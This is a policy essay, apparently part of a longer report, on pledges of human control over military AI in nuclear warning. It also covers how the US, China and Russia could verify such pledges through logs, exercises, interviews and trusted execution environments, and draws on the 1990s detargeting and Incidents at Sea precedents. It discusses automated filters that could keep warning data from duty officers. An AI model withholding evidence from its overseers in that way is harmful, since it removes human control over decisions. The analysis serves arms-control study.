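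If a radar has the same error rates as the satellites and its errors are unrelated to theirs, it will confirm the real attack but only about 0.1 of the 100 false alarms on average. When both sensors report an attack, the chance that it is real rises to 1 in 1.1, or about 91 percent. This is why American warning crews look for detection by both. If one program combines the two streams, however, a single fault can affect its reading of both. The officer then sees one high-confidence summary and cannot tell whether it comes from two detections or from one error counted twice.

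This arrangement satisfies the Lima statement because a person makes the decision to use nuclear weapons, and the statement does not address the quality of the information that person has. An American president or the CMC could install the filter without changing what Biden and Xi agreed to.

The answer is less certain under the broader 2022 wording. Deciding which signals count as an attack is surely an action "critical to informing" the decision. If officers can see the readings from each sensor and have time to question the summary, they are still involved in that action and arguably control it. If they see only the summary, they control only its delivery, and the arrangement probably fails to meet the 2022 wording. A Pentagon lawyer could still argue that people had designed, tested and monitored the filter, and that this was enough involvement.

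Both governments could also make a serious case for using the filter. Human crews make mistakes too, especially when they are tired or have too much data, and Kania accepts that combining information better might make a miscalculation less likely. The broader wording allows AI in warning as long as people still see enough of the evidence to disagree with the machine.

In the American chain of command, the senior officer on duty at a warning centre, who first judges whether an attack is real, is best placed to disagree with a program's summary of the warning data. The president has only a few minutes and is unlikely to spend them asking how the program weighs radar data. An order to implement the pledge should therefore name the duty officer and give that officer the authority to report that the summary is doubtful.

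No public text identifies China's equivalent officer. The CMC and the Politburo Standing Committee authorise a launch, but someone in the warning network or the Joint Operations Command Center presumably vouches for the warning first. Kania found in 2019 that Chinese strategists worried more about missing a real attack than about false alarms. Designers who shared that view would set the filter to flag more signals, which would produce more false alarms for officers to catch. After the recent purges, an officer may also think it riskier to tell superiors to ignore an attack warning than to pass it on.

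In Russia the General Staff would receive the warning and pass it to the president, so the responsible officer would probably be on duty at one of its command posts.

To apply the broader wording to the filter, a military would need orders roughly like the following. These are illustrations and do not come from any government.

| Step | Order for the warning filter |
|---|---|
| **Leader's statement** | People will control the information that leads to a nuclear decision, as well as the decision |
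| **Written policy** | No program may withhold warning data from the duty officer, or send a warning upward by itself |
| **Procurement requirement** | The contractor must show each sensor's reading beside the summary and store everything the program discards |
| **Testing standard** | Testers feed in false attacks and real-looking ones, and measure how often crews correct the program in the time available |
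| **Operating procedure** | The duty officer checks each sensor separately, then reports both the warning and any doubts |
| **Training** | Crews practise with a filter that is sometimes wrong, and instructors reward them for catching it |

Orders lower in the table depend more on people the two leaders will never meet. The testing standard is probably the hardest to write, because someone must decide how many of the program's mistakes a crew has to catch before the military can say humans are in control.

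### What counts as a major operation

The Shenzhen understanding, as Bessent described it, raises a different problem because it depends on a threshold. Udinmwen notes that the governments still have to decide which operations are "major" and how much human participation is enough. Two cases show how much discretion they have.

In one scenario, an AI program proposes 600 targets at the start of an air campaign. A commander reads the list for an hour and approves all of it, an average of six seconds per target. Over the next three days, the program schedules the strikes and, when a target has moved, substitutes another that fits the same description.

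The campaign is clearly major, but a human launched it, so it meets the standard that no major operation should start without a human. Bessent also said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes. Under that standard, a person must approve each replacement target, so the campaign fails. The Pentagon's 2012 definition of a human in the loop is stricter still, since it requires a person to select and authorise specific targets. A commander who approves a list of 600 targets doesn't meet that definition, because the program selected them.

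American doctrine has been moving towards this kind of case. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* carries a Bloomberg report on a revision of the US military's targeting doctrine, which the Pentagon approved in April 2026 without announcing it. The doctrine's chapter on the future describes a shift from systems in which a human initiates actions to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", and adds that the speed of war may require completely autonomous systems. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for "critical operational decisions" and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets by itself. The doctrine and the official can both be right, because the chapter describes a possible future and the official described the present. But if the military did adopt systems in which AI initiates actions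 and a human monitors them, it could still say that a human was involved.

The other case is a program that guards a military network. It detects an intrusion and, within seconds, disables the foreign server the attack came from. An officer approved the rule for doing this months earlier, but nobody approved this particular action. Most American officers would probably call it a small defensive step. Directive 3000.09 would not apply, because it excludes cyberspace capabilities.

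The action would look very different if the server also carried data for China's nuclear forces. Kania wrote in 2019 that no Chinese nuclear unit was known to be connected to the command platform the Rocket Force shares with other services, but that related systems seemed partly dependent on each other. Yuan also considers such connections dangerous, and reports that Chinese analysts list attacks on command and control among the ways AI could raise the risk of nuclear use. A PLA commander who lost part of a warning network might reasonably think a major attack had begun, even though the American program had only followed a rule about intruders.

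The number of aircraft or the size of a budget is therefore a poor measure of a major operation. The governments could instead call an operation major if existing rules require approval from the president or defence secretary on the American side, or from the CMC on the Chinese side. Officers would understand this definition at once, but it would cover different operations in each country, because Chinese leaders may keep decisions for themselves that an American regional commander can take alone. It would also miss the cyber case, because an automated response is designed to act without anyone's approval. The governments would need a separate rule that a person must approve any automated action that could reach the other side's warning or nuclear command networks, however small it appears.

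### How precise a pledge should be

Vague wording has advantages. The Lima sentence took a year of difficult diplomacy, and the two sides might never have agreed on it if they had tried to define "control". Xiao (2025), of Tsinghua University in Beijing, calls it a valuable precedent in *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, because it shows that rivals can still agree on dangers to humanity as a whole. Precise wording could also force each side to describe systems that it wants to keep secret. The right amount of human judgement varies from case to case, which is why a 2018 American government paper, cited by the Congressional Research Service, calls "appropriate" a flexible term. A ship's crew under missile attack has seconds to react, while the planners of an air strike may have days.

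The objection to a flexible term is that it lets each military decide for itself whether it has complied. Human Rights Watch (2023) argued that the Pentagon missed an opportunity to clear up the 2012 directive's ambiguities when it rewrote the text, which kept the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment." The problem is worse in an agreement between rivals. The Pentagon could count monitoring as control, the PLA could count the CMC's ultimate responsibility, and both could report full compliance without changing any program. Neither could accuse the other of a breach, because they would not have agreed on what counts as one.

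A draft American law suggests that more precision is possible without naming any secret system. In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a version of the defence act for 2027 that would spell out what human judgement requires. According to Liang, operators would have to be able to supervise a system, intervene or shut it down, and take manual control if it fails. The system would have to give them adequate monitoring data and keep records of how it selected targets. The draft would also forbid using AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, but it leaves out Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's proposed ban on AI in nuclear targeting. The House committee's version is less specific and defers more to the Pentagon.

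American and Chinese negotiators could discuss a list like the Senate's function by function without settling what "meaningful" means, which would also avoid part of Russia's objection. The PLA might still refuse, since even a list of functions would reveal something about how its systems work. But a vague pledge is worse for Washington than for Beijing. Chinese officials can work out roughly what the Pentagon means by human judgement from the American directive, the Senate's draft and GAO's findings, while American officials have no comparable Chinese documents. This difference has narrowed a little in the past year because the Pentagon has not published its new targeting doctrine.

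## What can be verified inside a command system

Even if both militaries wrote the orders that a pledge of human control requires, each government would still need a way to check that the other's forces obeyed them. Past arms control agreements mostly limited weapons, which other countries can see and count. The few that tried to govern what happens inside a command system included no way to check compliance.

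### Why weapons are easier to check than procedures

Arms control treaties refer to a state's own satellites and sensors as its *national technical means*. A state can use them without asking permission. The United States, for example, counted Soviet silos by satellite during SALT. Later treaties added inspectors, who visited bases and counted missiles and warheads.

The INF Treaty of 1987 banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but not the SS-25, and the two looked alike from outside. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, describe how inspectors could tell them apart without opening either missile, by using a radiation detector to measure the neutrons coming from the warheads. The SS-20 carried three warheads and the SS-25 only one, so they gave different readings.

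The two sides could agree on a neutron count even if they didn't trust each other. Fujimoto and Benz, who work at an American national laboratory, find no comparable measurement for AI. Researchers can partly trace how a neural network reaches an answer, but not well enough to produce evidence that all experts would accept.

A rule about who makes a decision leaves even less to measure. In September 1983 the Soviet warning system reported that five American missiles were on their way. Stanislav Petrov, the lieutenant colonel on duty, correctly judged it a false alarm. The satellites had detected sunlight reflected from clouds. An American satellite passing overhead could not have shown whether Petrov was weighing the evidence or just passing on the computer's warning.

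Software is also much easier to change than hardware. Adding warheads to a missile takes a crew and heavy equipment, so an inspector's count is probably still right a week later. A warning centre could load a different program minutes after the inspectors left and restore the approved one before they came back.

Governments face a similar problem in biology, where the same laboratories can be used for medicine and weapons. After decades of negotiation, they still have no formal verification system for the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention, which the Soviet Union secretly violated. Fujimoto and Benz expect military AI to be even harder to verify, partly because software is intangible and its supply chains are complex.

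### The 1994 pledge to stop aiming missiles

The closest precedent for a promise about what happens inside a command system is an agreement on where missiles are aimed. Bill Clinton and Boris Yeltsin began discussing this in Vancouver in April 1993, and their defence ministries continued the talks. On 14 January 1994 the two presidents announced that they would "direct the detargeting" of the strategic nuclear missiles under their commands by 30 May. The *Moscow Declaration* (Public Papers of the Presidents, 1994) adds that the two countries would no longer operate their nuclear forces day to day as if they were adversaries. Unlike the Lima statement on AI, the declaration named an order that each president would give and set a deadline.

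The Pentagon reported on 31 May that it had carried out the order. According to *Mutual Detargeting News*, a chronology from the Federation of American Scientists, the newer Trident and Peacekeeper missiles now held no target information. The 500 older Minuteman III missiles were aimed at the oceans because their computers needed a constant reference for alignment and could not be left blank.

Much less is known about what Russia did. The most detailed account comes from Bruce Blair, a nuclear command specialist at the Brookings Institution, in his March 1997 testimony to a congressional subcommittee, *Russian Nuclear Policy and the Status of Detargeting*. Blair (1997) reported that the Russian military had set its intercontinental missiles to a "zero flight plan" but left the wartime targets in their memories. The General Staff could use a computer network called Signal-A to re-aim every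 silo-based missile at the United States in ten seconds from its command posts.

Blair believed American missiles could return to their old targets just as quickly. As he later explained (Blair 2007), land-based launch crews enter the number of a war plan, which determines which target file each missile loads. Re-aiming was therefore already part of launching, so the pledge delayed neither side. According to *Strategic Detargeting a Very Small Comfort*, a commentary in the Russian newspaper The Moscow Times, the Minuteman missiles would take a while to re-aim. FAS put the time for both countries' missiles at seconds to minutes.

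The pledge might still have helped if a missile were launched by accident. An American missile would fall into the ocean, but Blair believed that a Russian one would automatically switch back to its main wartime target, which might be Chicago or London. According to the Moscow Times commentary, however, the agreement made an accidental nuclear war less likely. If Blair was right, the two presidents gave the same order and got different results because their missiles had different default settings, but American officials could not check this by looking at a Russian silo.

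Blair told Congress that no one knew for sure how Russia had honoured the agreement, because it made no provision for verification. A proper check would have been very intrusive, because American inspectors would have had to read the data in Russian guidance computers, including the list of targets. Even then, Russia could have changed the settings ten seconds after the inspectors finished.

By June 1997 Clinton had nevertheless told audiences at least 130 times that Russian missiles no longer threatened or pointed at Americans, according to a count by the Republican congressman Curt Weldon. In the debate recorded in the House of Representatives' *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 1998* (1997), Weldon recalled that the Pentagon had reported the year before that the United States could not verify this. He added that Igor Sergeyev, by then Russia's defence minister, had told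 American television that neither country could check the other's targeting. Weldon wanted the president to certify whether verification was possible, how long re-aiming would take and where a missile launched by accident would go. The Democrat Ron Dellums, who opposed him in the debate, shared the concern but preferred a report, arguing that nobody could certify such things.

In a March 1995 speech, Clinton mentioned the aiming of missiles and then praised the START treaty inspections that had begun that day. Thanks to them, he said, "each of us knows exactly what the other is doing". This was roughly true of the missiles the two countries were dismantling, but the inspections could not show where the remaining missiles were aimed.

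The Arms Control Association's *Yeltsin Offers (Confusing) 'Detargeting' Pledge* (1997) explains that supporters of the 1994 pledge valued it mainly as a sign of better relations. That makes it a *confidence-building measure*, a step such as a notification or data exchange that reduces misunderstanding without limiting weapons. In Paris in May 1997, Yeltsin seemed to go much further when he announced that Russia would remove the warheads from missiles aimed at NATO countries. His aides quickly explained that Russia would only stop aiming the missiles at those countries. Removing warheads takes time and inspectors could have confirmed it, whereas the aides' version required only a change of settings.

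### The 1998 pledge between Washington and Beijing

The United States tried to get the same promise on missile targeting from China before President Jiang Zemin visited Washington in October 1997. China insisted that both countries also promise never to use nuclear weapons first. Erlanger (1998), in *U.S. Seeks Pact With China on Targeting Missiles*, reports that American doctrine rejected no-first-use pledges as "essentially meaningless and unverifiable". American officials were also thinking of Japan and other Asian allies that relied on American nuclear protection. The objection about verification applied equally to the targeting pledge Washington wanted.

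China eventually dropped its condition. On 27 June 1998, in Beijing, Clinton and Jiang announced that their countries would not target "strategic nuclear weapons under their respective control at each other", in the wording of the White House's *Achievements of U.S.-China Summit* (1998). Jiang used nearly the same words at their press conference, according to a transcript from the USC US-China Institute. The two governments did not put matching wording on the public record after Shenzhen in 2026.

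The day before the announcement, Clinton's national security adviser, Sandy Berger, had given two reasons for wanting the pledge (White House, *Press Briefing by Mike McCurry and National Security Advisor Sandy Berger*, 1998). It would remove the danger of an accidental launch against American cities, and it would show that the two countries were no longer adversaries. At the next day's briefing, a reporter asked whether "under their respective control" in the pledge's text referred to weapons on NATO bases in Europe (White House, *Press Briefing by Mike McCurry, National Security Advisor Sandy Berger*, 1998). Berger replied that it meant all missiles under American control and that he would rather not be more specific. When a reporter asked again, he offered to discuss it later.

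The agreement with China required nothing new of the American armed forces. At a Defense Department briefing on 7 July 1998, spokesman Kenneth Bacon said that American missiles had not been aimed at any country since 1994. He thought some details of the agreement might still need working out, and he did not know whether it provided for visits to each other's arsenals. Diamond notes in *Sino-U.S. Summit Yields Modest Advances in Arms Control Agenda* that critics considered such agreements unverifiable and largely symbolic because either side could re-aim its missiles within minutes.

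The 1998 pledge probably changed little for China too, because China stored most of its warheads apart from its missiles. A missile without a warhead cannot start a nuclear war by accident, wherever it is aimed. The Rocket Force now keeps part of its arsenal on alert, so where those missiles are aimed matters more than it did then, and American officials still cannot check.

Governments could instead promise physical changes, but these would constrain their armed forces more. In the 1990s some analysts proposed *de-alerting*, which means making weapons slower to launch, for example by storing the warheads elsewhere. In *De-Alerting of U.S. Nuclear Forces*, a paper from an American weapons laboratory, Bailey and Barish (1998) objected that de-alerting would tempt an enemy to strike before the weapons were ready again, and that restoring the weapons in a crisis would look threatening. Nobody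 could see a missile being re-aimed, so re-aiming carried neither danger but could not be verified.

An AI agreement might borrow the physical approach by requiring that computers that analyse warning data have no connection to those that transmit launch orders. Inspectors could check this by tracing the cables, but they would need access to some of the most secret rooms in either country. The inspection also would not show whether an officer in another room trusted the software too much.

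### How much a check can prove

A check is useful only if a state that breaks the agreement is less likely to pass it than a state that complies. *Bayes' rule*, the standard formula for updating a probability in the light of new evidence, shows how much less likely it has to be. If *p* is the probability of compliance before the check, *c* the chance that a complying state passes and *v* the chance that a violator passes, then after a pass

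probability of compliance = (*p* × *c*) / (*p* × *c* + (1 − *p*) × *v*)

The following numbers are illustrative. Suppose American officials think China is equally likely to be keeping or breaking a pledge about its warning software, so *p* is 0.5. They ask China to sign a written declaration of compliance. About 95 percent of complying states would sign, and so would 90 percent of violators, because violators lose little by signing. If China signs, the officials' estimate of the probability of compliance rises to 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.90), or about 51 percent.

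Officials could also arrange a test, such as feeding a false attack into the system to see whether the crew catches it. If they start with a 50 percent probability of compliance, and 90 percent of compliers and 30 percent of violators would pass, a pass raises that probability to 0.90 / (0.90 + 0.30), or 75 percent. A failure lowers it to about 13 percent. Passing a second, unrelated test of the same quality would raise it from 75 to 90 percent.

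These gains depend on testing the same software that is in daily use. If violators can load an approved program for the test, perhaps 85 percent of them will pass. A successful test then raises the probability to only about 51 percent, no higher than the declaration did.

### Methods for checking AI in command systems

Most recent research on verifying AI agreements deals with the large data centres where companies train and run their most powerful models, rather than command systems. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) concentrates on uses of thousands of AI chips over several months. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) covers how to locate chips, detect large training runs and confirm the results of model tests. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial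 Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty, led by the United States and China, that would ban training above a set amount of computation and prohibit groups of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s outside monitored facilities.

A program that sorts radar readings might use too few chips to exceed any of these limits, and could still hide vital data from the officer on duty. Fujimoto and Benz suggest, as a hypothesis for others to test, that computing power might be a better indicator of danger in military AI than in AI generally. For the radar program, the amount of computation probably matters less than who sees the results.

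Some of the methods in this literature could still work inside a command system, and the table compares them with older methods. Its last column is partly inference because no government has published a procedure for permitting such checks.

| Method | What it would reveal | Secrets it would expose | Who would have to permit it |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Declared procedures** | The rules each military says it follows | Few, if the text lists functions without naming systems | US: the defence secretary. China: the CMC. Russia: the president, on the General Staff's advice |
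| **Observed exercises** | How much time people have, and who reports to whom | Reaction times and communication links | US: the president and defence secretary, plus Canada for NORAD. China: the CMC. Russia: the president and General Staff |
| **Exchanged testing standards** | How many machine errors a crew must catch | Error rates that could help an enemy fool the system | US: the defence secretary, with the Pentagon's testers. China: the CMC, with its equipment and joint staff departments. Russia: the defence ministry and General Staff |
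| **Interviews** | Whether officers describe the same practice as the written rules | Anything the officers know | US: the defence secretary and Strategic Command. China: the CMC, with political commissars. Russia: the General Staff |
| **Tamper-evident logs** | What a program displayed and when a person acted | Sensor coverage, false alarms and response times | US: the president. China: Xi, as CMC chairman. Russia: the president |
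| **Intelligence** | Systems or orders that the other side has not declared | The collecting state's own sources, if it uses the evidence openly | Only the leaders of the state collecting it |

Declarations are the easiest measure to agree on, but they prove the least. The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* proposes that military officials report regularly on their AI tools in nuclear operations, with independent audits. Governments would find the audits far harder to accept than the reports. Even honest reports might be hard to compare while governments lack shared definitions, a gap that SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, also notes. Declarations may be most useful later, when an incident or a defector's account contradicts one.

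Chatham House's *Xi and Trump won't discuss China's growing nuclear arsenal* (2026) suggests a first step that would require less of the PLA. Each government would share its analysis of particular AI systems and the dangers it sees in them, and the other could comment or correct mistakes. China had refused to discuss its warhead numbers before the May summit, so a procedure in which it only reacts to American papers might suit it better, though its replies would still be statements rather than proof.

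Exercises let outsiders time how quickly a launch order follows a warning. According to Blair, American observers watched Russia practise launching on warning in numerous exercises. He put the limits at three or four minutes to detect an attack and about as long for leaders to decide. If a simulated launch order came within ten seconds of a warning, no officer could have assessed the warning properly. A four-minute gap would be weaker evidence that an officer had assessed it, because the officer might have spent that time waiting for the computer. Invited observers would learn more than satellites or radio receivers can detect, but the host would choose the day and could also choose the software.

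A force's exercises may also differ from its leaders' intentions. In March 1997, Blair told Congress that launch on warning was Russia's main option. That August, General Vladimir Dvorkin, the head of a Russian defence research institute, told an American audience that Russia did not rely mainly on it. Bailey and Barish sided with Dvorkin, but neither exercises nor speeches could settle the question.

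Testing standards look more promising because two militaries could exchange the general method and keep the scores secret. Each might explain how its testers insert false attacks and how often crews have to catch them. The exchange would give each side some evidence of whether the other tests its crews, though the rules might exist only on paper. Trump ordered standard test methods for military AI only in June 2026, so the United States may not yet have finished methods to exchange.

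Both sides would learn more from joint tests if they could be sure they were testing the right program. Scher and Thiergart describe *trusted execution environments*, protected areas of a chip that could run only code both sides had approved while keeping each side's data hidden from the other. The tester would confirm that the model inside matched the model in daily use. Existing chips may not be secure enough against a determined government, and the science of testing AI is still young. A military would also have to let its rival confirm what its operational computers were running.

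Interviews need no new technology, and American and Russian officers held something close to them in the late 1990s. General Eugene Habiger, the head of Strategic Command, visited Russia in 1997 and 1998, and his second trip included nuclear storage sites. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Security of the Russian Nukes*, he describes meeting a detachment of nine at the Kostroma missile base. He cautioned that he had seen one facility and could only hope it was representative. He and the commander of Russia's missile forces then agreed to exchange security specialists.

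Habiger mostly looked at doors, fences and guards, but someone checking a warning filter would have to ask a duty officer when he last doubted the computer and what happened next. Baker and colleagues consider interviews relatively simple to conduct but are unsure how effective they are, because that depends on how well people lie. In the PLA, a commissar would probably attend the interview, and few officers would speak freely after the recent purges. Their paper also recommends protected channels for whistleblowers, but passing nuclear secrets to a foreign government is a serious crime in both countries.

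Tamper-evident logs could help a military show its rival what happened during an incident. A warning centre would record each alarm, what the program displayed and what the officer did. Software would compute a short digital fingerprint from each entry and the previous entry's fingerprint, so changing an old entry would alter every later fingerprint. The military could keep the log and send its rival only the latest fingerprint each day, from which the rival could not read the entries. If a false alarm nearly caused a war, the military could share the entries from the relevant minutes, and the rival could use the fingerprints to confirm that nobody had rewritten them.

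Such a log would show that an officer pressed a button, but not whether he considered the decision first. It would also miss any second system without a log. Baker and colleagues would go further and build logging into AI chips or attach monitoring devices to the cables between them, though many of these technologies don't exist yet. They might be acceptable in a commercial data centre, but neither military is likely to allow a device its rival helped design near its launch network.

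Intelligence is the only method that needs no consent from the other side. It could reveal an undeclared program or a secret order to ignore the pledge. But some of the best evidence would come from breaking into command networks, and if the other government discovered the intrusion, it might mistake it for the start of an attack. A government that cited its evidence in public could also lose the source. A president may therefore be convinced of a breach by intelligence he can't use to prove it to anyone else.

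Baker and colleagues designed their six layers of verification to be largely independent, so that a violator who defeated one would still face the others. The CMC would control access to the PLA's declared rules, its exercises and the officers available for interview. If it wanted to deceive, it could prepare all three together, so passing these checks would prove much less than passing three independent ones. An American defence secretary could do the same, although Congress and the press might uncover the deception.

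### Whether American openness makes verification one-sided

Some American officials might object that China already gets most of the verification it needs without giving anything in return, since the Pentagon publishes far more about its rules than the PLA does. There was a similar imbalance in 1994, when the Pentagon told the public what it had done with each type of missile, while Americans had to rely largely on Blair's research to learn what Russia had done.

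Military exchanges with China in the 1990s were also uneven. At the 1998 briefing, Bacon said two Chinese observers would sail with a large naval exercise near Hawaii and two more would watch an air exercise in Alaska. The Pentagon had also sent officials to China to explain its budget. China had not always invited Americans in return. The June summit produced a promise of reciprocal visits, but Bacon did not believe any American visit had been arranged yet.

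States keep most of their nuclear command procedures secret, although former officials have described an American launch order almost minute by minute. Nobody has published what a warning officer in Colorado sees on the screen, or which readings a program removes beforehand. A Chinese analyst can learn from public documents what the Pentagon requires, and from GAO that some program offices neglect those requirements. The analyst cannot learn from them whether the officer on duty can overrule the machine, because neither side can see inside the other's system, as Sergeyev pointed out about targeting.

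Openness affects the chance that a violation becomes public. Suppose, for illustration, that a secret American breach would leak within a year 30 percent of the time and a Chinese one 5 percent of the time, and that compliance never produces a false leak. After a year without a leak, a Chinese analyst who started at even odds should put the chance of American compliance at about 59 percent, while an American analyst with the same starting odds should put Chinese compliance at about 51 percent. Beijing learns more from the absence of leaks, but both governments remain far from certain.

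An agreement would not create this advantage, because the United States publishes its directives and holds its hearings anyway. Washington would reveal something new only if it opened exercises, test results or logs, and it could make each step depend on an equivalent Chinese one. It could fairly demand this for warning centres, since both militaries keep most of what happens there secret.

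## Hotlines and incident agreements between militaries

In 1972 the American and Soviet navies agreed on how their ships and aircraft should behave near each other. This avoided much of the verification problem, because a captain can see another ship cut across his bow without knowing what orders its crew received. The United States and China have since copied parts of this agreement and added telephone lines for emergencies. If an automated system causes an accident, officials will need a line like this to explain it before the other side retaliates.

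### The Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972

During the 1960s American and Soviet warships bumped each other, and aircraft made mock attacks on ships. In May 1968 a Soviet bomber crashed into the Norwegian Sea after several close passes of the carrier USS *Essex*, killing everyone aboard the bomber. The United States had proposed talks two months earlier, according to the Federation of American Scientists, and the Soviet Union accepted in November 1970. According to Smith's *Incidents‐At‐Sea Treaty, U.S.–Soviet*, naval staffs reached an agreement in only two nine-day sessions and kept politics out of the talks. The US Navy secretary, John Warner, and the Soviet navy's commander, Admiral Sergei Gorshkov, signed the agreement in Moscow on 25 May 1972.

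Pedrozo (2012), in *The U.S.-China Incidents at Sea Agreement*, goes through the rules article by article. The main ones are:

- Ships operating close together must stay well clear of each other and must not hinder the other side's formations.
- Ships that are watching the other side must keep far enough away to avoid a collision.
- Ships and aircraft must not simulate attacks, and ships must not shine lights on the other side's bridge.
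- Ships in sight of each other must use agreed signals.
- Aircraft must approach with caution, and must not perform aerobatics over ships or drop hazardous objects near them.
- Each side must give notice of actions that could endanger ships or aircraft, usually three to five days ahead.

A protocol in 1973 extended the ban on simulated attacks to non-military ships.

The rules do not define "well clear" in metres. Soviet negotiators wanted fixed distances, but the Americans refused, and the two sides had still not settled the point 45 years later, as Moss explains in an article for the U.S. Naval Institute. "Well clear" is as flexible as "appropriate levels of human judgment" in the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, but it caused less trouble because both navies already knew the ordinary rules for avoiding collisions and their officers met every year to argue about particular cases.

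### Why the navies ran it themselves

Complaints under the agreement go through the naval attachés in each capital, and naval officers lead the delegations at the annual reviews. The Hampton Roads Naval Museum (2018) credits much of the agreement's success to this arrangement, because some of the officers who managed it might also have to enforce it. Unlike the Soviet diplomats in the SALT talks, an admiral at an incidents review knew his subject firsthand and could help change how his ships and pilots behaved.

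The Soviet navy had its own reasons to want the agreement. Redden and Saunders (2012), in *Managing Sino-U.S. Air and Naval Interactions*, report that a Soviet interpreter privately told the Americans that naval leaders worried about young, inexperienced captains far from home. The agreement also made the navy the only Soviet service with a formal American counterpart, which helped it compete with the army for money and status. Redden and Saunders give more weight to broader causes: fear that an incident might escalate, the growing similarity of the two sides' surveillance operations, and better political relations.

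The navies kept the reviews quiet. The naval historian David Winkler, comparing the American agreements with Moscow and Beijing for the U.S. Naval Institute, recalls that the US Navy staff had a stamp reading "FOR US-USSR EYES ONLY" for papers for these meetings. According to an American diplomat who took part in one review in the mid-1980s, a Soviet admiral admitted that a Soviet pilot had broken the rules and said the pilot would be punished. The admiral could hardly have said so if newspapers had been reporting the meeting.

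The reviews were tested in 1980, a few months after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations* (Winkler 2022) describes how the Americans accused Soviet ships and aircraft of six violations around the USS *Harlan County* between 11 and 18 April. Two more incidents followed. The head of the US Navy considered postponing the review due in Moscow on 12 May. A Pentagon lawyer objected that Moscow might call a postponement a breach of the agreement, and that the review was the proper place to complain about violations. The Americans went but declined the lavish social programme, and their hosts kept pointing out that the Soviet navy had not invaded Afghanistan.

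Five years later the United States did postpone a review. Defence Secretary Caspar Weinberger moved the May meeting to November after a Soviet sentry in East Germany killed an American officer, Major Arthur Nicholson. Politics could therefore delay the navies' meetings, but the agreement survived.

### Whether it reduced incidents

According to Pedrozo, the number of incidents fell from 100 to 40 a year within two years of the agreement. In 1973, during the Yom Kippur War, nearly 150 American and Soviet warships gathered in the eastern Mediterranean without a serious incident.

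These figures alone do not show that the agreement caused the improvement. Redden and Saunders note that incidents had also dropped markedly from late 1968 through 1969, before negotiations began, and rose again in 1970. Relations between the two governments were improving in 1972 anyway. Most of the evidence is also American. In a review of Winkler's *Incidents at Sea*, McKinney (2019) points out that Winkler used almost no Russian sources, so it is hard to know whether Soviet officers thought their own side was usually at fault.

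Changes that followed particular complaints are better evidence. In 1983 the US Navy secretary, John Lehman, said that when a type of Soviet harassment became a pattern, the Americans raised it at the next review "and those practices stopped". The US Navy in turn changed how its aircraft joined up with Soviet bombers. In 1988 Soviet frigates deliberately bumped two American warships in the Black Sea, in waters the agreement did not clearly cover. At that summer's review a Soviet admiral called such voyages needlessly provocative. The head of the American delegation agreed and advised Washington to back off. The two governments settled the legal question the following year.

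The agreement did not stop Russia from later using close approaches to apply pressure. In February 2017 a Russian attack aircraft flew within 200 yards of the USS *Porter* in the Black Sea, and that November a fighter came within 50 feet of an American patrol aircraft. At a meeting in Moscow in May 2021, the two navies were still reviewing such encounters, according to MilitarySpot's *U.S. and Russian Navies Hold Annual Consultations* (2021). A review can correct a reckless pilot or a bad procedure, but it has much less effect on behaviour that a government has ordered.

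### The American agreements with China

The US and Chinese defence ministries signed the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement on 19 January 1998. Like the 1972 agreement, it provides for annual private consultations, but it lacks detailed rules of behaviour. American officials kept the phrase "incidents at sea" out of the title because it recalled the Cold War. Redden and Saunders found that the Americans mainly wanted to use the meetings to agree on how ships and aircraft should keep apart, while the Chinese wanted to discuss wider political and military disputes.

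The main dispute is over American surveillance in China's exclusive economic zone, which extends up to 200 nautical miles from the coast. The United States regards these operations as lawful and routine, while China considers them hostile. One PLA officer told Americans that his side cared about its people's safety, but "we care about national security more". If China wants the surveillance to stop, some danger of collision is useful to it, because it gives the United States a reason to run fewer missions.

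The Pentagon and China's defence ministry set up a defence telephone link in 2008. Because the ministry does not command the People's Liberation Army, the official who answers may have to ask the Central Military Commission what happened and what to say about it.

In November 2014 the two defence ministers signed a memorandum with rules for encounters between ships, including a ban on aiming guns, torpedo tubes or fire-control radar at each other. An annex on aircraft followed ten months later. The two navies' ships signal each other using a voluntary code that 21 Pacific navies reaffirmed in April 2014.

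On paper, China and the United States now have most of what the American and Soviet navies had. But changes in Chinese pilots' behaviour have not closely followed changes in the rules. In 2012 Pedrozo judged that they had intercepted American aircraft much more safely since 2001, although the two countries then had no bilateral rules for such encounters. Dangerous intercepts continued after the 2015 annex. Admiral Samuel Paparo, then the nominee to lead American forces in the Pacific, said he believed Chinese crews had received orders to be more aggressive. If he was right, better rules would not have helped much.

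Pedrozo also objects that a navy-to-navy agreement modeled on the 1972 one would not cover civilian ships and aircraft. Between 2005 and 2009, most of the ships and aircraft that harassed American vessels belonged to Chinese civilian agencies, and in 2009 cargo ships and trawlers also took part. Such an agreement would also not cover an autonomous vessel operated by a coast guard or a private company.

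### The EP-3 collision of 2001

On 1 April 2001 a Chinese naval fighter collided with an American EP-3 surveillance plane about 70 miles from the island of Hainan. The Chinese pilot died, and the damaged American plane landed at a Chinese military airfield. The Congressional Research Service's *China-U.S. Aircraft Collision Incident of April 2001* (2001) records that China held the 24 crew members for 11 days, and that the two governments disagreed over who had caused the collision, whether the United States should apologise, and whether China could inspect the plane.

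Diplomats handled the crisis, although it had begun between two air crews. The American ambassador, Joseph Prueher, met a vice foreign minister on the first day (Tate, 2001, *U-S Plane China*). On 4 April the foreign minister, Tang Jiaxuan, asked him for an apology, and Prueher refused (USINFO, 2001). Many analysts came to believe the PLA controlled what China's leaders heard about the cause of the collision, and that this left the foreign ministry little room to negotiate.

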